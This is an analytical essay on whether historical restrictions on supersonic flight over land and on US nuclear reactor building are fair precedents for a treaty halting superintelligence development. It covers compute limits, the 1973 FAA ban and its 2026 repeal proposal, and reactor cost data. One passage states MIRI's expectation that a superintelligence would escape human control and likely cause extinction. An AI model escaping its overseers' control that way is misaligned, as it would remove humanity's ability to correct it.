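# Valuable technologies held back by regulation and public opposition, and what they show about halting AI

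## The claim that societies have already given up valuable technologies

Campaigners and researchers who want governments to pause or halt the development of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that societies have already given up technologies that promised large economic gains, because people feared the dangers or objected on ethical grounds. They frequently cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory. They conclude that societies can also decline to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Sceptics answer that the older technologies were worth far less, or that cost and paperwork stopped them without anyone deciding to give them up.

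Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how advanced AI may develop, made this claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace listed technologies whose research or uptake seemed drastically slower than it could be because of concern about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetic modification of foods, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. Grace guessed at the economic value of these technologies and did not try to measure it. Grace concluded that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces opposing those choices are "feebler than commonly thought".

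The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, relies more heavily on the nuclear case. Two of its researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In its online supplement, under the heading *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they write that the United States "essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry" through onerous regulation. They regret this and think that governments regulate most things too much, complaining in the same passage about drug approvals, housing rules and licensing exams for hairdressers. But they argue that a society able to do this to a useful source of energy is also able to do it to a technology that would kill everyone.

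MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, made the same argument in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). When the host suggested that governments had slowed nuclear power to a crawl, Bourgon agreed and called the outcome "kind of a tragedy", but still accepted it as a proof of concept.

Past restrictions can serve as a precedent for halting AI even if they were unwise, but only if societies meant to give up the technology. Later regret casts some doubt on that. If Americans lost their nuclear industry through an accumulation of rules that nobody meant to end it, the case is good evidence that a country can lose a valuable technology, but much weaker evidence that a country can decide to do without one.

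Other advocates draw on a wider range of examples. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), cites nuclear power, human cloning and the early limits on recombinant DNA research, in which biologists first banned and then regulated experiments that splice genes. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, cites biological weapons, nuclear tests in the atmosphere, nuclear weapons in orbit, gene-splicing and cloning. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human ability in every area.) Its author admits that there was no direct economic incentive to build biological weapons or test bombs in the open air, and that the incentives for AGI might be far larger than those behind any technology on the list. That is a good reason to spend more time on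 reactors and crops, which companies had already built and were selling.

Supersonic flight appears on none of these lists, nor in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a catalogue broad enough to include airships. It is still a useful comparison because the legal facts are unusually clear. In 1973 the US government banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land.

### The halt that MIRI proposes

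Bourgon describes superintelligence as a system better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. Bourgon thinks the gap between such a system and humans would be more like the gap between a person and a mouse than the gap between Einstein and an average person. MIRI's researchers expect that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would escape human control and probably cause human extinction. They want no one to create one until the field knows how to build it safely.

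Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to bring this about. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to recruit every other country. The central rule limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times as much computation (4 × 10²⁴ operations).

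To enforce the rule, the coalition would track down AI chips and allow large groups of them only in monitored facilities. A group is large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since these would let developers build equally capable models with less computation. People could keep using today's models, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

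Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a moratorium that would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which could take decades of research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

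Few people doubt that governments could write such a treaty, but there is dispute over whether they would sign it and keep to it. One objection draws on technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix which technologies people develop, whatever anyone chooses. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expressed a version of this view to the New York Times in 2019, in a remark that Lovely quotes in order to attack it: "Technology happens because it is possible." A more practical objection concerns rivals. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking about an exchange at Davos in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wished for a slower pace but said that stopping alone would not help, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic answered that China was not going to stop. Historical cases bear on both objections. A single valuable technology that people could have had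 but chose to forgo is enough to refute strict determinism. The worry about rivals is harder to answer and requires a more specific kind of case.

### Losing a technology and giving one up

Much of the disagreement comes from words such as "stopped" and "gave up", which cover very different events. Five terms keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone value | The benefit a society would have had from a technology, minus the benefit of what it used instead | A commuter swaps a car that saves an hour a day for a train that saves fifty minutes, and forgoes ten minutes |
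| Substitute | Another way of getting nearly the same benefit at a similar cost | A baker who has run out of butter uses margarine |
| Deliberate restraint | A decision by people with authority to do without a technology because of its dangers or harms, accepting that this has a cost | Parents refuse to buy a trampoline, knowing how much the children would enjoy it |
| Friction | Delay or expense caused by rules, procedures, prices or local disputes, without anyone having decided to give the technology up | A homeowner drops a loft conversion because the permit would take a year |
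| Value capture | The share of a technology's benefit that its builder can collect as profit or power | A café owner keeps the price of each coffee, while a neighbour who plants a shade tree earns nothing from the people who sit under it |

The value a society forgoes by restricting a technology is different from the value any one actor could have captured by developing it, and the difference matters for AI. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. By Grace's account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Those deaths suggest that the forgone value was very large. But they are weak evidence of how much a manufacturer would have earned, and so of how hard anyone with money was pushing against the ban. A restriction may survive for decades, even if it does the public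 enormous harm, when no single company or government stands to gain much by breaking it. AI Impacts built its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* around this distinction, looking for cases in which some actor could have expected to capture substantial value but held back because of the harm to others.

Restraint and friction are harder to separate, because many real cases contain both. A legislature may ask only that reactors be safe, but the regulator then tightens its rules year after year and seldom loosens them, a process known as a regulatory ratchet. Investors eventually leave, though nobody voted to end nuclear power. Opponents who do want to end a technology, but lack the votes for a ban, can also use permit hearings and lawsuits to stop it, and from the outside their campaign will look like ordinary delay. Lovely's phrase for what happened to nuclear power, "stifling regulations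 and outright bans", covers both restraint and friction. The If Anyone Builds It supplement goes further and groups nuclear regulation with exams for nail care, though states that require those exams are not trying to end manicures.

### Five tests for a precedent

A historical case supports the advocates to the extent that it passes five tests: value, cause, intent, durability and reach.

A technology that a society gave up counts as valuable only if the society lost much compared with its next best option. People easily keep a promise when they lose little by it. The 1963 treaty that ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a fair example, since both countries moved their testing underground, as *What if we just didn't build AGI?* acknowledges.

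Even where the loss was large, the restriction may not have caused it. Technologies stall for many reasons, chiefly weak economics. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious attempt to develop it as a drug until 1939, although some 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illness in 1930 alone. No regulator or protest movement stood in the way. If mould research had been banned in those years, people could easily have made the mistake of attributing the whole delay to the ban. The test of cause is therefore what would have happened to the technology under looser rules.

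The loss of a technology counts as restraint if giving it up was the purpose, and otherwise as friction. Cases of friction still have some value for the advocates, because they support Grace's point that economic incentives are weaker than people suppose: procedure alone was enough to overcome them. But MIRI's proposal asks governments to deliberately refuse a technology they believe to be enormously profitable because they judge it too dangerous, and losing a technology by regulatory accident gives them no experience of doing that.

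A ban's durability is best judged by whether it lasted when the benefit of lifting it rose. For a ban on oil drilling, the useful evidence comes from years when the price of oil doubled and the ban stayed in place. Its survival while oil was cheap is weak evidence and can easily mislead, even if it lasted a long time.

A restriction's reach depends on whether it held across borders or the activity just moved. On this point, the record may support the advocates more than it first seems to. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that innovation clusters in a few cities and does not usually move abroad when regulation crushes a cluster, so one country's rules can slow a whole field. It also grants that other countries can copy a technology much more easily once it exists.

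Most restrictions can be useful even if they are temporary or apply in only one country. A country that bans supersonic flight over its territory spares its people the noise even if other countries allow it, and they still benefit from forty years of quiet if the ban is then repealed. If MIRI is right about the danger, a halt to superintelligence would have to be lasting and worldwide to succeed, because one developer in one country could put everyone at risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did nothing about other countries, they would gain perhaps a couple of years.

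A halt on AI would also become harder to maintain over time, unlike a ban on noisy aircraft. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, collects estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability, and they range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the threefold rate, a training run of 10²² operations, the bottom of the range that the draft treaty would monitor, would match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. At the sixtyfold rate, this would take about fourteen months. The treaty limits research to prevent this, so those limits would have to last as long as the halt. Barnett adds that political pressure against restraint grows as businesses, armies and households come to depend on AI, because they would visibly give up more and AI companies would have more money and influence for lobbying. A lapse might also be impossible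 to undo, since nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a trained model is gone.

MIRI's researchers mostly turn to arms control for precedents on reach. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and Bourgon points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. These agreements are evidence that rivals can check on one another. But they restrained weapons, which companies do not sell to the public, so they are little help in judging whether governments will turn down a large and growing commercial benefit. The advocates depend on the civilian cases for evidence on that question.

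## Supersonic flight over land and the ban of 1973

In the early 1960s, American, British, French and Soviet planners expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel. Today no airline operates one, and since 1973 the United States has forbidden civil aircraft to exceed the speed of sound over its territory. This looks like the clearest of the three civilian cases because a regulator identified a harm, prohibited it and has kept the prohibition in force for more than fifty years. It is much less clear that the ban is why passengers still cross the country at the speeds of the 1960s.

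### How a sonic boom works

An aircraft creates pressure changes in the air that spread outward at the speed of sound. At lower speeds these changes run ahead of the aircraft and disperse, but an aircraft flying faster than sound outruns them, and they pile up into shock waves that trail behind it in a cone, like the bow wave of a motor boat. The sine of the angle between the cone's edge and the flight path equals 1/M, where M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. The cone therefore narrows as the aircraft speeds up, and at Mach 2 the angle is 30 degrees. As the shocks travel down, they usually merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people on the ground hear a crack like thunder as they pass.

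An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it stays supersonic, not just when it "breaks the sound barrier", as many people think. A cone of shock waves follows the aircraft, and everyone in its path hears a boom. In *The Supersonic Transport* (1974), the physicists Primack and von Hippel describe a "boom carpet" tens of miles wide under the whole supersonic part of a route. If the carpet is 50 miles wide, a single flight from New York to Los Angeles covers about 120,000 square miles, roughly the area of New Mexico. An airport can insulate or buy the houses near its runways, but no airline could do that for everyone living under a coast-to-coast route.

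Engineers measure the strength of a boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Overpressures are tiny compared with atmospheric pressure, which is about 2,100 psf at sea level. Concorde, the British-French airliner, produced about 1.94 psf on the ground when it cruised at Mach 2 and 52,000 feet. Someone riding a lift down 25 feet experiences the same change in pressure without noticing. A boom startles people because the change is so abrupt. The pressure rises in three to six thousandths of a second, according to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation.

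### Oklahoma City, 1964

In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the federal government to paying for an American supersonic transport, or SST. The proposal he sent to Congress limited the sonic boom to 2 pounds per square foot (psf) during acceleration and 1.5 psf during cruise. In it, officials guessed that the public would accept 1 psf, react here and there at 1.5, and probably object at 2, particularly at night. They compared 2.5 psf to an explosion or thunder at close range.

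The FAA, which ran the project, then tested the boom on Oklahoma City. From February to July 1964, Air Force jets flew over the city faster than sound eight times a day and produced 1,253 booms. The agency had picked a place friendly to aviation, where one job in four was in aircraft manufacturing, according to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014), and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate the choice, although the FAA had not consulted residents or their elected officials. The FAA received 655 complaints in the first week.

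The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago measured the reaction. Its interviewers questioned almost 3,000 adults three times each, at distances of up to 16 miles from the flight track (Borsky, 1965, *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*). They introduced the interview as a general survey about life in the area so that people would bring up the booms unprompted, and most did. The FAA had planned booms of 1.5 psf and later 2 psf, but weather and other practical problems kept the actual booms weaker.

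| Period in 1964 | Typical boom under the flight track | More than a little annoyed | Felt like complaining | Could learn to live with eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 19 April | 1.13 psf | 37% | 16% | Over 90% |
| 20 April to 14 June | 1.23 psf | 44% | 23% | 81% |
| 15 June to 25 July | 1.60 psf | 56% | 22% | 73% |

Borsky attributed the growing annoyance mainly to the louder booms, and partly to people having had to put up with them for longer.

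The last figure in the table has been interpreted in two ways. Borsky wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of residents felt they could live with the booms, while Primack and von Hippel wrote that "only 73 percent" did. Primack and von Hippel's reading is more useful for a national airline service, because the other 27% would have included millions of people with representatives in Congress.

The Oklahoma City tests may also have made the boom look more acceptable than it was. The jets never flew at night, and even in the loudest period the typical boom was weaker than Concorde's. Attitudes to the project also mattered a great deal. Among residents who thought that the SST was essential to the country, that local booms were unavoidable and that they did no damage, 92% could accept the booms at the end of the study, compared with 57% of those who believed the opposite on all three points.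 Borsky expected most American communities to fall between those extremes. He found no sign that residents with work or family ties to aviation answered differently, but more than three-quarters of all residents recognised how much the city depended on the industry.

Fewer than 5% of residents contacted the FAA's complaint centre. That is poor evidence that the rest were content, since 70% did not know where to complain and only 4% saw a very good chance that complaining would do anything. Accounts differ on the totals. News 9's *Mysterious 'Boom' Comes 50 Years After Infamous Oklahoma Sonic Boom Study* reports 12,389 calls and letters to the centre, while Primack and von Hippel report more than 15,000 complainants, almost 5,000 claims for broken glass and plaster, and $218,000 in compensation. Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms* gives a far smaller compensation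 figure, $12,845 paid to 229 people, perhaps because it leaves out later awards. Engineers who monitored a set of test houses found no significant damage, yet more than 40% of residents believed that booms had damaged their own homes.

By then, people in many other cities had also heard sonic booms. Gizmodo reports that the FAA flew 150 supersonic flights over St. Louis in 1961 and 1962, which brought about 5,000 complaints and 1,624 damage claims. According to a history published by NASA, people filed 38,831 claims against the Air Force for boom damage between 1956 and 1968. The Air Force approved 14,006 of them. Some owners said the booms had killed their pets or driven their livestock insane.

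### The campaign, the subsidy and the rule

In 1968 the director of the FAA's SST project, General Jewell Maxwell, still predicted that people would come to accept the boom as they had accepted other unpleasant side effects of progress in transport. Meanwhile the planned aircraft grew. Boeing had won the design contest with wings that would swing back in flight, but later admitted that the machinery was too heavy. The replacement design weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's limit, and engineers expected it to produce a boom of 2 psf in cruise and 3.5 psf while accelerating. That was well above the level that Kennedy's officials had compared to an explosion. An unnamed official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

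Organised opposition began in March 1967, when William Shurcliff, who had helped to administer an electron accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings and at weekends, and built a machine in the attic to address newsletters to some 4,000 members. He sent press releases to about 200 newspapers, with maps of the "bang zones" that regular supersonic routes would create, and compiled a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies. Primack and von Hippel, who plainly admired the campaign, credit Shurcliff more than anyone else with making it impossible to fly SSTs over the United States. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, the historian David Suisman starts the story earlier, with the Swedish aeronautical expert Bo Lundberg, but also treats the boom as the key to the opponents'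 victory.

Experts advising the government were also turning against the programme. When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he ordered two reviews of it. One panel reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the booms intolerable. Another saw "a large element of doubt" about whether the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets. The second review, by outside technical experts, recommended that the government stop paying for the prototype. Nixon went ahead anyway in September 1969, conceding only that the SST would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. There were signs that officials hoped to lift that restriction later.

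Their main reason for continuing was foreign competition, as it is in the dispute over AI. Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde, the Soviet Union had its own SST, and Pan American World Airways had taken options on six Concordes just before Kennedy's announcement. Primack and von Hippel compare the result to an arms race. They write that the officials involved seemed to realise that the aircraft was premature and might be uneconomic and a nuisance, but saw no way out of the international competition. Nixon gave the same reason as Kennedy, saying that the United States should continue to lead the world in air transport.

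Congress ended the funding in 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 were already flying, so Congress was leaving a race that two presidents had told the country to win, and it did so without any agreement from the other side. But by then the rivals did not worry legislators much. One of Nixon's own panels had concluded that the foreign threat was not materialising, because Concorde faced noise limits at airports and high costs per seat.

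After the vote in 1971, Boeing was still free to continue with its own money, but it stopped. The ban was a separate FAA rule, proposed in April 1970 and issued in final form in March 1973. It forbade civil aircraft to fly faster than Mach 1 in the United States without special authorisation. Researchers had been unable to identify a level of boom the public would accept, and nobody could reliably control or monitor booms in flight, so the agency regulated speed as the simplest way to prevent them. The agency explained in the rule that it did not object to supersonic speed itself. It thought aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it created the special authorisations partly so that builders could demonstrate this.

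After Concorde began regular service to the United States, people on the coast heard booms from aircraft still over the ocean. In 1978 the FAA extended the restriction, prohibiting supersonic airliners flying to or from American airports from causing booms that reached American soil, even if the aircraft was outside the country.

### Whether the ban stopped the supersonic airliner

The American SST was cancelled two years before the ban took effect, so the final rule cannot have caused the cancellation, though the prospect of a ban may have contributed. The FAA had continued to base many of its forecasts on the assumption that the SST would fly supersonically over land. Nixon's concession in 1969, followed by the proposed rule in 1970, removed those routes from any realistic business plan. But the business plan was weak even with overland routes. The manufacturers competing for Kennedy's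 contract could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large subsonic jets. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy's proposal used, had concluded that there was "no economic justification" for the programme.

Concorde is a better test, because its builders finished it and airlines could buy it. Only fourteen entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, the national carriers of the countries that had paid to develop it. They could fly at full speed between some of the richest cities in the world by crossing the Atlantic, where the American ban on supersonic flight over land did not apply. Other airlines did not want the aircraft. Pan American and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, two months before the FAA's rule became final. Both knew the rule was likely, but Pan American also objected to Concorde's short range,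 small payload and high running costs.

All three complaints were well founded. On a flight to New York, Concorde burned about as much fuel as a Boeing 747 but carried roughly a quarter as many passengers. Oil prices then rose steeply at the end of 1973. Tickets cost more than first class on an ordinary jet, so Concorde had few potential customers. It could reach New York from London or Paris, but it could not cross the Pacific, where its speed would have saved the most time, without stopping to refuel.

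Opening overland routes would have helped Concorde, which easily had the range to fly from New York to Los Angeles and on many routes across Europe and Asia. In an article reposted by Energy Daily, NASA argues that restrictions in the United States and elsewhere greatly limited the options for earning revenue. A larger market might also have paid for a second version with better engines. But extra routes would not have changed the fuel bill for each seat, and Concorde was unlikely to make money over land when most airlines refused to fly it even across the Atlantic.

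The Soviet Union allowed supersonic passenger flights over land, which the United States had banned. Its airline, Aeroflot, began flying passengers on the Tu-144 between Moscow and Alma-Ata, almost entirely over land, in November 1977, but stopped after about seven months. Legal permission and an eager government were not enough to keep the service going. However, the Tu-144 was unreliable, so its failure does not show what a good aircraft could have earned.

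Estimates of what the market would be worth without a ban are scarce, and the people best placed to make them have usually had a stake in the result. In the 1960s the FAA both forecast demand for the SST and managed its development. In 2026 the agency was again working under a president's order to promote supersonic flight, but this time it declined to estimate the market's value. Its proposal lists the number of routes, the size of the aircraft, the price of a seat and the industry's profits as unknown. The only benefit the FAA quantifies is a saving of about $2.4 million in paperwork over five years.

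The ban may have done more damage by discouraging new designs. As its critics stress, a limit on speed gives manufacturers no reason to make the boom quieter, because a silent supersonic airliner is as illegal as a loud one. In an essay against the ban on its fiftieth anniversary, Eli Dourado argues that a boom of 75 decibels, on a scale designed to reflect how loud sudden noises seem, would certainly be acceptable. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, puts Concorde's typical boom at 105 to 110 decibels. People hear a drop of ten decibels as roughly a halving of loudness, so a boom of 75 would seem about an eighth as loud as one of 105. Had the FAA limited noise instead of speed in 1973, engineers might have spent the following decades trying to meet that limit.

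No one can measure the value of those missing aircraft, but the record of exemptions gives a hint. The FAA has issued only four special authorisations since the ban began. The first went to SpaceShipOne, a privately built rocket plane, in 2003, and the second to a Gulfstream business jet in 2010. The others went to Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company that wants to build a supersonic airliner, in 2024, and to Hermeus, for an unmanned aircraft, in 2026. The authorisations cover only testing, so they could not support an airline, which surely discouraged investors. But if many companies had believed they were close to a profitable supersonic aircraft, more than two would probably have asked to test one over land in the ban's first fifty years.

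### The order of 2025 and the proposal of 2026

On 6 June 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*. The order instructed the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025 and to finalize noise standards by June 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). The agency missed the first deadline and published its proposal on 2 July 2026.

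The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. An operator could fly faster than Mach 1 over the United States if the overpressure on the ground stayed at or below 0.11 psf, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's. The operator would first have to show the FAA, through flight tests or validated computer models, that it could stay within the limit on ordinary flights. It would then not need permission for each route. Loud booms would remain illegal outside authorised test areas.

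For now, the practical way to meet such a limit is a technique called Mach cutoff, which relies on sound travelling faster in warm air than in cold. At cruising height, where the air is around −57°C, the speed of sound is about 660 miles per hour. Near the ground on a mild day, it is about 760. An aircraft flying at 740 miles per hour at cruising height is therefore supersonic and produces a shock wave, which heads forward and down. The wave's lower edge enters warmer air first and moves faster than the part above, so the wave turns as it descends. It is travelling level when it reaches air in which the speed of sound equals the aircraft's speed, and then it bends back up. Because 740 miles per hour is below the speed of sound near the ground, the wave turns back before the boom gets there.

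People below hear a faint rumble, which NASA's researchers compared to background street noise. In still air, these figures allow a top speed of about Mach 1.15 (760 divided by 660). Wind, temperature and high ground change the limit along the route, so the crew needs good weather data and software that calculates how fast the aircraft can safely go. NASA tested the technique in a research project called FaINT, and Boom demonstrated it in February 2025 with the XB-1, a small test aircraft.

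Mach cutoff would restore only part of the speed that the ban ruled out. Ignoring wind, climb and descent, the 2,450 miles from New York to Los Angeles take about 4 hours 15 minutes at 575 miles per hour, a normal speed for an airliner. They would take about 3 hours 20 minutes at 740 miles per hour and about 1 hour 50 minutes at Mach 2. Mach cutoff would therefore save a passenger a little under an hour, while an aircraft as fast as Concorde would save almost two and a half hours. The FAA promised a drastic reduction in travel times in its announcement of the proposal, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), but Mach cutoff, the technique on which the proposal mainly relies, could not deliver that over American land.

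Going much faster without a loud boom requires a differently shaped aircraft. NASA was flight-testing one, the X-59, as of July 2026, according to the FAA's page *Supersonic Flight*. Its design keeps the shock waves from merging on the way down, so that people hear a soft thump. NASA also plans to study how communities respond to the quieter sound. The FAA's proposal would not allow flights whose thumps exceed 0.11 psf, and the agency says it needs more research first.

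The FAA derived the 0.11 psf figure from two sets of measurements, the FaINT flights and a 1980 study of faint secondary booms that Concorde caused in New England. Below that level, the instruments picked up only rumble and pressure changes that nobody heard, so the figure is close to a definition of no boom at all. The FAA chose it because, as in 1973, the agency lacked the data to determine what level of boom the public would tolerate.

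By early December 2026 the FAA had not issued a final rule. The public had until 17 August to comment. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond reported in *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) that environmental groups and noise campaigners were already signalling opposition. The agency also needs a second rule, covering noise at take-off, at landing and in supersonic cruise, and aims to complete both by mid-2027. It does not expect any manufacturer to seek certification for an airliner under the first rule alone.

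Congress has moved in the same direction. The House passed the bipartisan Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act by voice vote on 24 March 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version on 22 July, but the full Senate had not voted on it by early December. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) explains that the House bill would require the FAA to allow supersonic flight without special authorisation, provided that no sonic boom reaches the ground. The bill therefore keeps the condition that campaigners against the boom would have cared about most.

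### The ban and the five tests

Supersonic flight over land is a weak example of a valuable technology held back. Concorde's passengers saved a few hours but paid more than a first-class fare, while subsonic jets took everyone else to the same places for much less. Supersonic flights over land would have benefited a small number of travellers and exposed everyone underneath to the noise. Some of the lost value may lie in quieter supersonic aircraft that the speed limit discouraged. Advocates could fairly count this, but nobody has shown that it was large.

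The 1973 ban reliably kept civil sonic booms away from American homes, but it did not cause the collapse of the supersonic airliner, which was already losing money, customers and political support for other reasons. People who cite supersonic travel as a technology that regulators took away are attributing the effects of fuel prices and poor range to regulation.

The ban passes the test of intent most convincingly. The FAA had spent years promoting the SST and had built its forecasts on overland routes, so its officials knew what they were closing off. They acted to prevent a specific harm, after trials on the public and a national argument. Like the halt that MIRI wants, the ban was conditional, and would end if someone found a way to fly without the boom. The two cases differ in how people could learn of the harm. The FAA could send booms over one city for six months, count the broken windows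 and stop. If MIRI's researchers are right, no one could safely run a trial of superintelligence, and governments would have to act on a forecast that voters could not check for themselves.

The United States hardly needed other countries' cooperation, because a sonic boom disturbs only people near the flight path. The one exception was Concorde, whose booms reached the country from over the ocean, and these were easy to stop because the airlines flying it wanted to land at American airports. An AI developer abroad might need no American permission at all, so the case offers little guidance on the worldwide enforcement that a halt would require.

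The ban's durability is harder to judge. It has lasted fifty-three years, but for most of that time keeping it required little sacrifice, and it met serious commercial pressure only when companies such as Boom began designing new airliners in the 2010s. Within about a decade, a president had ordered its repeal and the House had voted for it. That speed should worry advocates of an AI halt. So far, however, the reform has kept the purpose of the original rule. Concorde would still be illegal over land, and the FAA is proposing to permit only supersonic flight without a boom on the ground, which it said in 1973 it might one day permit.

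That could change with the second rule. The FAA has asked for evidence in favour of limits other than 0.11 psf, and it intends to weigh what communities will accept against what is economically reasonable and technically feasible when it sets a lasting standard for supersonic cruise. Manufacturers who want to fly much faster than Mach cutoff allows will have reason to press for a higher limit. If the agency grants them one that allows disruptive booms over populated land again, commercial demand will have overridden the restraint.

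## Why reactor building stalled in the United States

American electric utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the 1970s and have built very few since, though no federal law has ever forbidden companies to build them. The ban on supersonic flight over land, by contrast, was a single rule with a clear date and purpose.

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated civilian reactors, predicted that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. It had earlier predicted an even higher share, according to AI Impacts. Nuclear power's actual share reached about 20% in the late 1980s and has stayed there. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that utilities ordered more than 200 nuclear plants in the 1960s and early 1970s and later cancelled more than 100. By the end of 1988, 110 had operating licences.

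MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares blame onerous regulation, as many supporters of nuclear power do. Other analysts give more weight to weak demand for electricity, high interest rates and badly run construction projects. The disagreement matters for the argument about AI because a country that stops building reactors when it no longer needs the power gives up little.

### Overnight cost, levelised cost and the learning curve

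Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, so the price of nuclear power depends mostly on construction costs. Construction, including interest, makes up 60% to 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). For a natural gas plant, fuel alone can make up 70% of the cost.

Analysts usually compare reactors by overnight construction cost per kilowatt of capacity. Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if builders finished it in one night, so it excludes interest. A reactor of 1 million kilowatts with an overnight cost of $5 billion comes to $5,000 per kilowatt.

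Levelised cost is a way to compare a reactor with a coal or gas plant. It is the average price at which a plant must sell its electricity to cover construction, fuel, upkeep and a normal return to investors. It equals the present value of all future costs divided by the present value of all future output. If these are $6 billion and 100 million megawatt-hours, the levelised cost is $60 per megawatt-hour.

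In most industries costs fall with practice, and the learning curve describes how quickly. If x is the total capacity an industry has built so far, the cost of the next unit is roughly C₁ × xᵇ, where C₁ is the cost at the start and b is a constant. The learning rate, 1 − 2ᵇ, is the share by which the cost falls each time total capacity doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, a cost of $5,000 per kilowatt falls to $4,000 after one doubling and $3,200 after two. A negative rate means that costs rise, so at −50% each doubling raises the cost of the next plant by half.

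Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They found that costs rose unusually steeply in the United States, and concluded that nothing inherent in the technology makes it more expensive over time. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, used the same data to calculate learning rates relative to the world's total nuclear capacity, and found that these rates changed abruptly.

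| Country | Learning rate before the turn | Learning rate after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% |
| France | 34% | −28% |
| West Germany | 28% | −82% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% |
| India | 7% | −54% |
| South Korea | started building in 1972 | 33% |

The cost of building reactors in the United States began to rise in the late 1960s. From then on, it nearly doubled each time world nuclear capacity doubled. Costs began to rise two to four years later in the other countries, except South Korea.

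The rise in construction costs after 1970 is well established, but the earlier fall is less so. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016) that many of the early reactors were demonstration plants, some a hundredth the size of a modern one. Utilities bought the next group under turnkey contracts, in which the manufacturer promised a finished plant at a fixed price. Neither group is much help in estimating what a large reactor costs to build. Koomey and colleagues also argue that overnight costs leave out interest, which grew as construction took longer, so the true rise was even steeper.

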